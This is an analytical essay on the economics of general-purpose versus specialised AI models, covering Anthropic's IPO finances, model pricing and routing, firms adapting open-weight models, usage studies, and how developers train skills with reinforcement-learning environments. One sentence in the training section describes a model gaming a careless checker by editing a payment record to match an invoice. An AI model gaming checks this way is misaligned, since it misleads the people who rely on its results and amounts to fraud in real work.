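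Companies sometimes pay for the tests as well. LIMS's *Can ChatGPT win a Fields Medal?* reports that Epoch AI apologised for not initially disclosing that OpenAI had funded its FrontierMath benchmark. The undisclosed funding led to suspicions that OpenAI's models had an unfair advantage on it.

Researchers can also gain prestige from task-specific systems such as AlphaFold, for which Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

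Famous mathematical problems offer similar prestige to the developers of general models. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that 25 Fields medallists objected to this use of their subject in September 2026, a week after AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics. In their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), the medallists accept that AI can solve major problems and could speed up real mathematical study, but they object to companies treating the solutions as benchmarks. Mathematicians use famous problems to test whether they understand a subject better, and much of the value comes from the years of talks and simplification that follow a proof. The medallists say that rushed announcements leave no time to isolate the new ideas or credit earlier work.

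Terence Tao, one of the signatories, also worries about the effect on other researchers. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he writes that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first, which would give mathematicians a reason to stop sharing promising ideas.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicts that these objections "will not age well". In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he points out that mathematicians have already had to accept computer-assisted proofs, and human proofs too long for any one person to absorb. Groups of mathematicians could interpret AI proofs in the same way. This answers the worry that nobody will understand the proofs, but not the complaint about incentives, since a company gains little from the slow work of explaining a proof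 once it has had its publicity.

These demonstrations, like the perfect olympiad scores, are poor evidence about general and specialised AI unless the company explains how it trained its model. Jim Portegies, a mathematician at Eindhoven University of Technology, told Scientific American that commercial interest leads companies to keep key details private. Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof's olympiad results in 2024 but took more than a year to publish its methods in a journal.

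## Market evidence: what developers sell and what buyers choose

Most research comparisons leave out the buyer who pays for the result. Company accounts, price lists and surveys fill part of that gap. Anthropic had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public in November 2026, so its finances are among the easiest to examine.

### What Anthropic earns and owes

Anthropic's revenue rose 12-fold in 2025, to nearly $4.6 billion (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition*, 2026), but it lost more than $8 billion on its operations (程, *Anthropic招股书，全招了*, 2026). *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026) added third-quarter results. The quarterly figures below come from Rijo's summary in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026), and those for the first quarter are calculated by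 subtraction.

| Period | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | −$1.7 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | +$1.0 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic blames the third-quarter loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice, which costs more than capacity ordered years ahead, and on $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. The net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but Nolan (2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*) explains that most of it was an accounting charge. Investors hold notes that convert into shares, and when the shares rise in value, Anthropic records a larger debt but pays out no cash. Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*) calculates that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in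 the first half of the year.

Anthropic's accounts fit the theory of high fixed costs and low running costs. According to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), the company spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models in the first half of 2026. Serving customers took about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue, leaving 85 cents for everything else. At that rate, Anthropic needed about $11.4 billion of revenue in six months to pay for the research computing alone, before salaries. A developer of AI for a single profession could not spend that much unless the profession was very large.

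Future bills are larger. By 10 November Anthropic had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the year after September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. The bills through 2030 average about $106 billion a year. Some contracts require payment even if Anthropic doesn't use the capacity.

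Anthropic's customers have not made commitments to match its own. About 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use, and many can cut back or leave at short notice. If every customer spent $1 million a year, Anthropic would need 70,700 of them to cover the next year's commitments. By September 2026 it had more than 1,900 customers spending over $1 million, including about 250 spending over $10 million. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company has to order capacity years before it knows the demand. It would lose customers to competitors if it ordered too little, and could be unable to pay if it ordered too much. He said Anthropic plans around a pessimistic forecast, near the 10th percentile.

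A wide market makes this gamble safer because unrelated customers rarely all leave at once. Suppose a developer expects $10 billion a year from one industry, but the true figure is equally likely to be $5 billion or $15 billion. If it commits to $9 billion of computing, it has an even chance of falling $4 billion short. Now suppose the $10 billion comes from 100 industries, each equally likely to bring in $50 million or $150 million, independently of the others. Revenue then falls below $9 billion only about 2% of the time. Real industries are less independent, since a recession or a better rival model would hurt sales to all of them.

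In principle, a company could fill the same data centres with thousands of specialised models, because the chips can run any of them. But it would have to develop each model and find buyers for it, whereas it could sell the same general-purpose model to programmers and insurers without retraining it.

A developer that sells a general model can still get much of its revenue from a few customers. Two unnamed customers each accounted for about 12% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. 程 notes that some investors guessed they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, programming tools that also offer models from Anthropic's rivals.

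### What revenue cannot show

Revenue is hard to compare between developers because they count sales through partners differently. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model and the cloud company keeps $30, the developer can report either $100 or $70. The Information put OpenAI's revenue for the first quarter of 2026 at about $5.7 billion, according to Augment Pulse, against Anthropic's $4.7 billion. But Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* says Anthropic's method makes its revenue look larger than that of companies that report only their own share.

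Prices can also be low for strategic reasons. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a market in which one developer sells a general model to a company that builds a product on it, and a rival developer arrives later. As the company uses the first model, it learns that model's weaknesses and how to adapt it. Much of that knowledge would be useless with another model, so switching becomes more expensive.

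In an invented example, a developer cuts its annual fee from $10 million to $6 million. The customer spends the year adjusting its product to the developer's AI model, and moving to an equally good rival would then cost it $5 million. In the second year, the developer can charge almost $5 million more than the rival and keep the customer, which more than recovers the $4 million discount. Xu and colleagues find that this strategy is profitable only if customers learn a lot that they can't take elsewhere. When they learn little, the developer earns more by charging a high fee from the start. Their economic model shows when a discount would make sense, but it doesn't measure how many developers offer one for this reason.

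Anthropic's accounts suggest that its prices overall are well above its running costs. Korinek and Vipra had reported doubts about this in 2024, but in the first half of 2026 Anthropic's revenue was almost seven times what it spent on serving customers. Some heavy users on fixed monthly subscriptions may still cost more than they pay. Competition is also pushing prices down. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters.

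Share prices are weaker evidence because they include guesses about the distant future. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share*), or about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Some investors also had a separate interest in its growth. Companies in the AI chip supply chain invested $26 billion alongside the share sale (Parekh, 2026, *AI*), and they earn more when Anthropic buys more computing.

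Bundling also makes buyers' preferences hard to infer. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* predicts that Claude may appear inside software that companies already use, whether they choose it or not. An office that gets a general model with its email subscription may use it for summaries without comparing it with a specialised tool. This would look like demand for general-purpose AI in usage figures.

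### Cheaper general models

Developers also sell cheaper general models, so a buyer who finds the best one too expensive doesn't have to specialise. The testing company Artificial Analysis compares general models on its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. Office work, programming, science, and general knowledge and reasoning each make up a quarter of the score (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The costs in the table are what the company would pay for an average task at list prices.

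| General-purpose model | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 65 | $26.54 |
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | 44 | $6.95 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, low setting (OpenAI) | 41 | $0.18 |
| Muse Ember 1.1 (Meta) | 41 | $0.08 |
| Muse Ember (Meta) | 36 | $0.14 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | 36 | $0.41 |

The top score comes from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, and most of the others come from Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). Muse Ember costs about a fiftieth as much per task as Muse Wonder and scores eight points lower. Part of the cost gap reflects how expensive Muse Wonder is, since OpenAI's model scores within three points of it for less than 3% of the cost. Four weeks after releasing Muse Ember, Meta replaced it with a version that scored five points higher and cost about 40% less per task, according to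 Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember 1.1 scores 41 on the Intelligence Index* (2026).

An average score can hide what matters to a particular buyer. Muse Ember matched the more expensive Muse Wonder on a test of automating office software, so a company that needs only that skill would gain nothing from Muse Wonder. But on a test of factual knowledge, Muse Ember answered only 21.1% of questions correctly, against 50.5% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. It declined to answer 64% of the questions, which limited its false answers.

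Cheap general models reduce the savings in running costs that are one of the main reasons to specialise. At Muse Ember 1.1's price of 7 cents per million input tokens, the mail-order company's daily bill falls from 75 cents to 35 cents, excluding output tokens. The large email provider's falls from $750,000 to $350,000, which is still enough to justify its own classifier.

The cheapest model per task is not always the cheapest way to get the work done. Amazon's Ergo, a general model that anyone can download, passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%, as The Rundown AI reported in December 2026. Suppose Opus costs $1 per task, Ergo costs 10 cents, and a person has to repair each failure at a cost of R dollars. The average costs per task are

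Opus: 1 + 0.15R

Ergo: 0.10 + 0.35R

Opus and Ergo have the same total cost per task when R is $4.50. If a failure takes half an hour of a programmer's time, worth perhaps $50, the total is $8.50 per task for Opus and $17.60 for Ergo. Ergo is the better choice when failures are cheap to fix or a failed attempt can be thrown away.

### Routing and small models

Many companies use routing, which means sending each task to the cheapest model that can handle it. At the same prices, a company could try Ergo first and pass only its failures to Opus. If Opus can solve everything that Ergo can, this solves the same 85 of 100 tasks for $45 instead of $100. The company needs a way to tell which answers failed, such as running the program. If checking each answer costs more than 55 cents, the saving disappears.

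A router can also choose between two models before either answers. In *RouteLLM* (2024), Ong, Almahairi and colleagues used people's judgements of which of two answers was better to train a router that divided questions between GPT-4 and a cheaper model. In their tests, routing kept 95% of GPT-4's performance while cutting costs by about 35% on school mathematics and 85% on general conversation, so the savings depend heavily on the mix of tasks.

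Time matters as well as money. Fable 5.2 took about 44 minutes per task on the index, so *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) recommends calling such models only when faster, cheaper ones get stuck. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) likewise finds it no better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes and recommends it for long or difficult tasks. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 costs 20% less than the previous version, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

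Some researchers think most of the work done by AI agents should go to small, specialised models. An agent that handles an insurance claim may read a form, look up a policy, check a date and write a letter. Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues at NVIDIA argue in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) that such steps are repetitive and narrow, so a small model fine-tuned for each would be enough. They say a model with 7 billion parameters costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much to run as one with 70 to 175 billion. After examining three open-source agents, they judged that small models could handle 40–70% of the calls made to large ones. These are estimates, since they did not rebuild the agents and compare results.

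Benthall and Clark (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Validity Is What You Need*, starting from reliability. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, it gets four steps in a row right only 66% of the time. Getting all four right 90% of the time requires 97.4% accuracy at each step. A business therefore has to define what counts as a correct result and test every step. Once it has done so, they argue, it can often replace the large general model with one that is smaller, faster and easier to inspect. They work at Monitaur, which sells software for overseeing AI, so they have a commercial interest in testing.

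Belcak and colleagues' argument, like Belova and colleagues' proposal, is weaker where the work keeps changing, since each change means new tests and perhaps a new model. Developers have also begun to sell cheap general models that compete with specialised ones for stable, repetitive jobs. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) promotes Muse Ember for calling tools, extracting information and routing, the same repetitive steps for which Belcak and colleagues recommended specialised models. Small models may well take over much of agents' work without many companies having to train their own.

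### Companies that trained their own models, and some that stopped

Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, moved away from relying on a custom model. In 2024 it worked with OpenAI to train a general model further on the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of American case law. According to OpenAI, lawyers at ten large firms preferred the custom model's answers to GPT-4's 97% of the time. In May 2025 Harvey announced that it would also offer models from Anthropic and Google. It reported that seven general models now did better on its own legal benchmark than the Harvey system first tested on it less than a year earlier. Harvey still does specialised work, but more of that work now goes into legal sources, tests and the steps of each task.

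Even a very rich company may prefer to buy a model rather than build one. After delays to a new version of Siri, Apple announced in January 2026 that it would base its next models on Google's Gemini, which it called the most capable foundation after an evaluation. Bloomberg had reported a price of about $1 billion a year. Apple's own models were also meant for many tasks, so it was choosing between building and buying rather than between specialised and general AI. But a company that can't profitably keep up with the best general models will also struggle to build specialised ones on a base of its own.

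Cursor moved in the other direction. Its programming tool originally depended on other developers' models, which it still offers. In October 2025, Cursor released Composer, a model trained by reinforcement learning to edit real programs with the tools a programmer would use. Cursor claimed Composer was four times as fast as models of similar ability. Composer 2 followed in March 2026, at 50 cents per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, a tenth of the price of Anthropic's Opus at the time. Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight general model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A Cursor employee said the base accounted for about a quarter of the computation used to train the final model.

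This was a good investment for Cursor because it had a huge volume of similar requests, records of which suggestions programmers accepted, and a way to check many results automatically by running the code. Serving requests itself also reduced its payments to Anthropic, which had become a competitor through Claude Code. Harvey had fewer of these advantages, since legal arguments can't be run and checked like code.

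Customer service has some of the same traits. Intercom, whose Fin agent answers customers' questions, announced its own adapted model in 2026 and said the model resolved slightly more questions than the leading general models at a much lower cost. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company's customer-service agent used 13 models and relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which he called "fast and cheap". These are the companies' own accounts, and neither published enough for outsiders to calculate the full cost, including staff.

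Adaptation is popular. Xu and colleagues cite a count of more than 150,000 adapted versions of Qwen on the model-sharing website Hugging Face in August 2026. The count includes experiments and abandoned projects, so it doesn't show how many earn money. None of the companies that adapted a model in these examples trained its main language model from scratch. Cursor and Airbnb paid little or nothing towards pretraining the open-weight models they used.

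### Where task-specific systems earn the most

Advertising earns far more than general-purpose models do. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion, nearly all of it from advertising, while Anthropic's was $4.6 billion. Advertisers pay Meta mainly for access to its billions of users, not for the software that chooses the ads. But if better ad selection raised Meta's revenue by 1%, it would bring in another $2 billion a year, enough to pay for a large training run.

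Software that chooses ads has to predict, in a fraction of a second, how likely a person is to respond to each of many ads. It learns mainly from clicks and purchases. Suppose a general model read 100 tokens about each of 1,000 ads. At Muse Ember 1.1's price, that would cost 0.7 cents. If showing an ad brought in one cent, the cost of the model would take up most of the revenue, even if it made good predictions and answered in time.

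Larger and broader models are nevertheless entering this business. In late 2025 Meta described GEM, an ads model that it trains on thousands of graphics processors with data from across its apps. GEM is too large to choose every ad itself, so Meta uses distillation to pass what it has learned to the smaller models that do. Meta said this raised the rate at which ads led to purchases and other actions, by 5% on Instagram and 3% in Facebook's main feed. GEM is broad within advertising but can't do unrelated work such as drafting contracts, so Meta is still paying for a specialised system.

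Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, two Netflix executives, estimated in *The Netflix Recommender System* (2015) that recommendations influenced about 80% of the hours people watched, and that personalisation and recommendations saved the company more than $1 billion a year by keeping subscribers. Netflix has since built one large model of viewing behaviour to support many of its separate recommendation systems. YouTube has come closer to having a general-purpose model recommend videos directly. In *PLUM* (2025), Google researchers describe giving each video a short code and training Gemini further on viewing histories, so that it can predict the code of the next video a person will watch much as it predicts the next word. General pretraining helps because the model can already use titles and descriptions, including those of new videos with few views.

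Investors in self-driving have paid heavily for a specialised system before it earns much. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion in February 2026, when it was providing about 400,000 rides a week. At an assumed average fare of $20, those rides would bring in about $400 million a year. A car has to react within a fraction of a second and can't depend on a distant data centre, and regulators want evidence of how that particular system performs on real roads.

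So far, general models help to train and test self-driving systems, while a specialised model drives the car. In *EMMA* (2024), Waymo's researchers fine-tuned Gemini to plan a car's path from camera images. The model did well on several tests, but it could process only a few images at a time, did not use the car's laser sensors and needed a lot of computation. Waymo uses Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes, to simulate rare events such as tornadoes.

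### What buyers report

Surveys of companies mostly favour general models, but investors in those models sponsor some of the best-known surveys. For *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025), Menlo Ventures, a large investor in Anthropic, surveyed 495 American executives who make decisions about AI. It estimated that companies spent $37 billion on generative AI that year. Respondents built 24% of their AI applications, down from 47% a year earlier, and bought the rest. The survey also ranked Anthropic first, with 40% of companies' spending on language models, a result that benefits Menlo.

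Customers who prefer to buy software may still choose specialised products. Menlo estimated that $3.5 billion went to products designed for a single industry, such as tools that write up doctors' appointments. Many of these products run on general models, so the same purchase can count as spending on both a specialised product and a general model.

Menlo's 2024 survey of 600 executives found that companies had fine-tuned only 9% of the models they used in their products and operations. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, surveyed 100 technology executives for *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*. Some said they needed less fine-tuning because newer models followed instructions well enough. The survey also found that 37% used at least five models, up from 29% a year earlier, but the sample is too small to draw much from that rise.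 Executives who agree to such surveys are also probably more enthusiastic about AI than most.

Usage records don't depend on what executives remember or want to admit. *State of AI* (2025), by OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz, analysed over 100 trillion tokens sent through OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers switch easily between models. By late 2025, about a third of the tokens went to open-weight models. Among these, models with fewer than 15 billion parameters were losing share to larger ones, which is evidence against a rapid move to small models. However, both publishers have a commercial interest in the market they describe, since OpenRouter sells access to other developers' models and Andreessen Horowitz is one of its investors. The data also probably miss companies that run small models on their own computers, because they have no reason to send their requests through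 OpenRouter.

The surveys have the same gap. Menlo asked about generative AI, so its spending estimate leaves out most of the systems that rank ads, detect card fraud or predict when a machine will fail. These sources are useful for comparing language models, but they can't show how much business the older task-specific systems have lost, if any.

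## How demand for particular skills shapes general models

A developer that sells one model for thousands of tasks still has to decide which tasks to improve next. Pretraining gives the model some ability at many tasks, but improving each skill in post-training takes staff, examples and computation. A model can therefore stay general while improving mainly at what a few groups of customers will pay for.

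### Where invention pays

Economists study this under the name "directed technical change". In Acemoglu's *Directed Technical Change* (2002), inventors choose which of two inputs, such as skilled and unskilled labour, to make more productive. The price effect draws them towards the scarce input, because goods made with it sell for more. The market size effect draws them towards the abundant one, because more people can use the invention. In symbols, the profit from improving technology for input H, relative to input L, is

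V_H / V_L = (p_H / p_L)^(1/β) × (H / L)

The first factor is the price effect, where p is the price of the goods that each input makes and β is a constant between 0 and 1. The second is the market size effect. The two are linked, since a larger supply of H makes its goods cheaper. Which effect is stronger depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. With existing technology held fixed, doubling H relative to L multiplies the profit ratio by 2^((σ − 1)/σ). If σ is 2, the ratio rises by 41% and invention shifts towards the input that became more plentiful. If σ is 0.5, the ratio halves and invention shifts towards the scarcer input. According to *14.452 Economic Growth*, a set of MIT lecture slides on the theory, the market size effect will probably be stronger in many cases.

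Medicines provide some evidence that demand shapes innovation. In *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), Acemoglu and Linn studied how drug development responded as American baby boomers aged, which enlarged the market for drugs taken by middle-aged people and shrank the market for those taken by young people. They estimated that a 1% larger potential market led to 4–6% more new drugs.

AI complicates the theory because it can replace workers as well as make them more productive, but the theory's two forces still apply. Suppose a country has 2 million programmers who earn $130,000 a year and 3 million clerks who earn $35,000. A tool that saves a tenth of the programmers' time is worth up to $26 billion a year to their employers. The same saving for clerks is worth up to $10.5 billion, although there are more of them.

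This reasoning assumes that inventors know what customers need. Bresnahan's account of early computing depends on inventors not knowing this, and he names Acemoglu's model as one he departs from. He expects technologists to learn about demand after a product goes on sale, by observing what people buy. General AI models reduce the disagreement because a company that runs a model for its customers can also study what they ask it to do, whereas a chip maker learns little more than who bought the chip.

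### What people use general models for

The June 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, a recurring study of how people use Claude, reports that computer and mathematical occupations account for roughly 30% of Claude usage but only 4% of American jobs (Anthropic, 2026). Even so, most conversations in Anthropic's chat assistant and in Cowork, its tool for office work, produced something other than code. Explanations made up 17%, documents and reports 15%, guidance 11%, and code and other technical work about a sixth.

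Counting conversations understates how much technical work matters to a company that charges by the token. Among work conversations, those that built an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth as many as the median. Building one app thus used as many tokens as 15 or more explanations. Conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as those from the worst-paid third, but there were large exceptions. For example, pharmacists earn almost three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about their tasks used a twentieth as many tokens.

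A classifier matched each task in these conversations to the occupation that usually does it, so a teacher who writes a program can count as a programmer. The figures also cover only people who chose Claude, and Anthropic had already put a lot of work into Claude's programming ability. Some of the 30% is probably a result of that work as well as a reason for more of it.

ChatGPT use looks quite different. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations, while programming made up only about 4% of messages. Their random sample covered about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Over that period, the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70%. The sample included only consumer accounts, so it missed programming done with OpenAI's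 models through company accounts or code editors. It also ended before agents became common.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI, helps fill that gap. It compares Codex, OpenAI's tool for agents that write programs and do other work on a computer, with ChatGPT over the 28 days to 11 June 2026.

| Accounts | Users active on Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
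|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI staff | Almost all | 99.8% |

Fewer than 1% of individual users used Codex, but they produced about a sixth of all tokens. Software tasks were the largest category in every group. A developer that measured demand by tokens rather than users would work on programming agents instead of advice and writing.

People use a model for what it already does well, so a developer that follows its own usage records may keep improving those skills and neglect a larger demand that the records don't show. In November 2026, Anthropic published a study of 207,049 sessions in which people used Claude for research. *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that data analysis accounted for 33.7% of the Claude sessions and 48.1% of those in Claude Code, but that the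 scientists Anthropic surveyed ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results.

### Why programming drew so much effort

Programmers are expensive, and their employers were among the first to pay heavily for AI tools. Johnston and colleagues describe software as a field where AI's output is useful, economically important and "comparatively easy to verify". Lawyers and doctors are expensive too, but ease of verification sets software apart, and it matters a great deal for training.

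Suppose a programmer fixed an error in a shopping website and wrote a test that failed before the fix and passed after it. An AI developer can give a model the old code, hide the fix and ask for a repair. Running the test grades each attempt in seconds at almost no cost. Public code collections hold millions of such changes, often with a note on what each was for, so the same material can be used for both pretraining and reinforcement learning. A legal brief has no equivalent test, and experienced lawyers may disagree about which of two drafts is better.

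Mathematics helps separate the effects of easy checking and demand. Few companies buy proofs, yet developers have trained hard on mathematics, where a program can check an answer or a formal proof. Legal work has rich customers but is slow and expensive to check, and general models took longer to become dependable at it. Demand seems to determine which skills developers want, but how easily work can be checked strongly influences which ones they get first.

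AI developers are also customers for their own models' programming skills. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked, and that the company was producing more code per person. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of agents in October was worth $2,400 at list prices. In a survey of 101 people there, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

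AI developers also benefit from using programming skill in-house, because it speeds up work on every other skill. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. It judged that help from AI probably explained most of the increase, though it had no controlled experiment to confirm this. If it is right, teaching a model to program might repay the cost even if the developer couldn't sell any of its code. A company that builds only a medical model gets much less of this benefit, since reading X-rays doesn't help train the next model.

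People's reading time limits the gain, and more code can't remove that limit. Wilmers and colleagues found that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

### From a chosen skill to a trained model

Suppose usage records and sales staff both suggest that customers want a model to match invoices with payments. The developer first needs a training environment, a simulated task with automatic scoring. A contractor might build an imitation of an accounting program, fill it with made-up invoices, and write 1,000 tasks, each with a checker that compares the final accounts with the correct ones.

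The model then attempts each task many times. In a common form of reinforcement learning, training strengthens the steps in attempts that score above the average for that task and weakens those in attempts that score below it. If 16 of 64 attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task.

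If a model's success rate on a task is p, the variance of its scores is p(1 − p). The variance is highest at a 50% success rate, where it is 0.25, and falls to about 0.05 at 95%. Environments therefore become less useful for training as the model improves, and the developer has to keep buying harder ones. Checkers also need fixing, because a model may learn to pass a careless check by editing the payment record to match the invoice, which would be fraud in a real office.

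After training, the developer tests the model on tasks it kept out of training and checks whether older skills have got worse. If the results are good, it releases the model and spends some of the revenue on the next training environments. It then uses customers' complaints, such as those about mismatched invoices, to decide which tasks to write next.

Spending on environments grew quickly. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Epoch AI interviewed people in the business a few months later, and most quoted prices between $200 and $2,000 per task. At those prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. The $1 billion is only about a tenth of what Anthropic spent on research computing in the first half of 2026.

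The invoice project shows why a developer of general models can afford to train such a narrow skill. At $1,000 per task, the environments cost $1 million. Suppose the training run costs another $4 million, and the new skill brings in $20 million of revenue, of which $17 million remains after serving customers. The developer gains $12 million because it already has a model that can read English, recognize an invoice and operate software. A new company would first have to build or obtain such a model.

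### Benchmarks of paid work

Developers need to know whether the training helped with the work people do. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, tests models on 1,320 tasks, such as writing a nurse's care plan or producing an engineer's design, from 44 occupations. OpenAI chose nine large sectors of the American economy and then, within each, the mainly computer-based occupations with the highest total wages. Choosing occupations this way in effect built the market size and price effects into the test. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks, and other professionals compared the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which was which.

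The best model at GDPval's launch, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. General models had become competitive with professionals on well-specified office tasks within about six months. GDPval tasks come with the necessary files and a clear request, though, and most jobs also involve working out what the client wants and revising the result.

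Benchmarks built from freelance jobs are closer to whole projects. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer (February 2025) used more than 1,400 programming jobs that had paid freelancers $1 million in total, and the best model at the time completed jobs worth about $400,000. The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, covered 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. When it came out in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of them to a standard a client would accept. Models have improved a great deal since, but the gap between that score and GDPval's from a month earlier shows that the same model can seem close to replacing office workers or far from it, depending on the tasks chosen.

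Paid jobs are also an incomplete target for training. Much useful work is unpaid, such as the tutoring and everyday advice common in ChatGPT's usage records, so a benchmark weighted by wages largely or entirely omits it.

### How uneven the skills are

Research is the work OpenAI most wants its agents to do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often they finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures.

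| Task | Earlier estimate | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | – | 79% (August to October) |
| Writing code that runs models for users | – | 25% (August to October) |

OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. Suppose agents succeed at 70% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If researchers assign equal numbers of each, the overall success rate is 40%. If they learn to assign four easy tasks for every hard one, the rate rises to 58% with no improvement in the model.

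The gap between 79% and 25% is harder to dismiss, though the two kinds of task may also differ in length. Both are part of the daily work of an AI company, and the lower score is in programming, the skill that developers have trained most. The gap probably exists because a failing training run has a few familiar signs, such as a sudden jump in errors, while code that serves a model has to be fast as well as correct, on particular chips and inside a large private system that appears in no public collection. Programming covers many skills, and success on contest problems or website repairs doesn't guarantee success at writing this kind of code.

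An agent's usefulness depends as much on the cost of detecting its failures as on how often it fails, so a higher success rate doesn't always make an agent more useful. Suppose each attempt at writing serving code costs $50 in computation and $50 in an engineer's time to check. At a 25% success rate, a working result takes four attempts on average and costs $400, the same as two hours of the engineer's time at $200 an hour. A monitoring agent that catches 80% of faults could still miss one that wastes several million dollars of training before anyone notices.

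Choosing what to research has been harder to train than carrying it out. The OpenAI researchers interviewed for the report still criticised the agents' judgement, and credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also tentatively finds that the best agents struggle with open-ended research, and *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reaches the same conclusion from early results on a new test. Skills tend to be harder to train when they are hard to check automatically, and nobody can write a quick checker for whether a research idea will matter.

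The gap may not last. The same OpenAI researchers said that Codex helped produce key insights about pretraining for the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and one had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the skills used in AI research are becoming harder to measure.

### Variants for particular fields

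When one field is valuable enough, a developer may sell a separate version of its general model for that field. OpenAI, for example, adapted its own GPT-5.2 into GPT-5.2-Codex, which it describes as optimised for programming agents and better at long tasks and large projects.

OpenAI soon merged its coding line into its general one. When it released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, it said that the new general model included the programming abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding variant. OpenAI had developed the skill in the variant before adding it to the main product. Keeping one model saves the cost of testing and serving two, and customers don't have to switch models when an agent writes a program and then a report about it.

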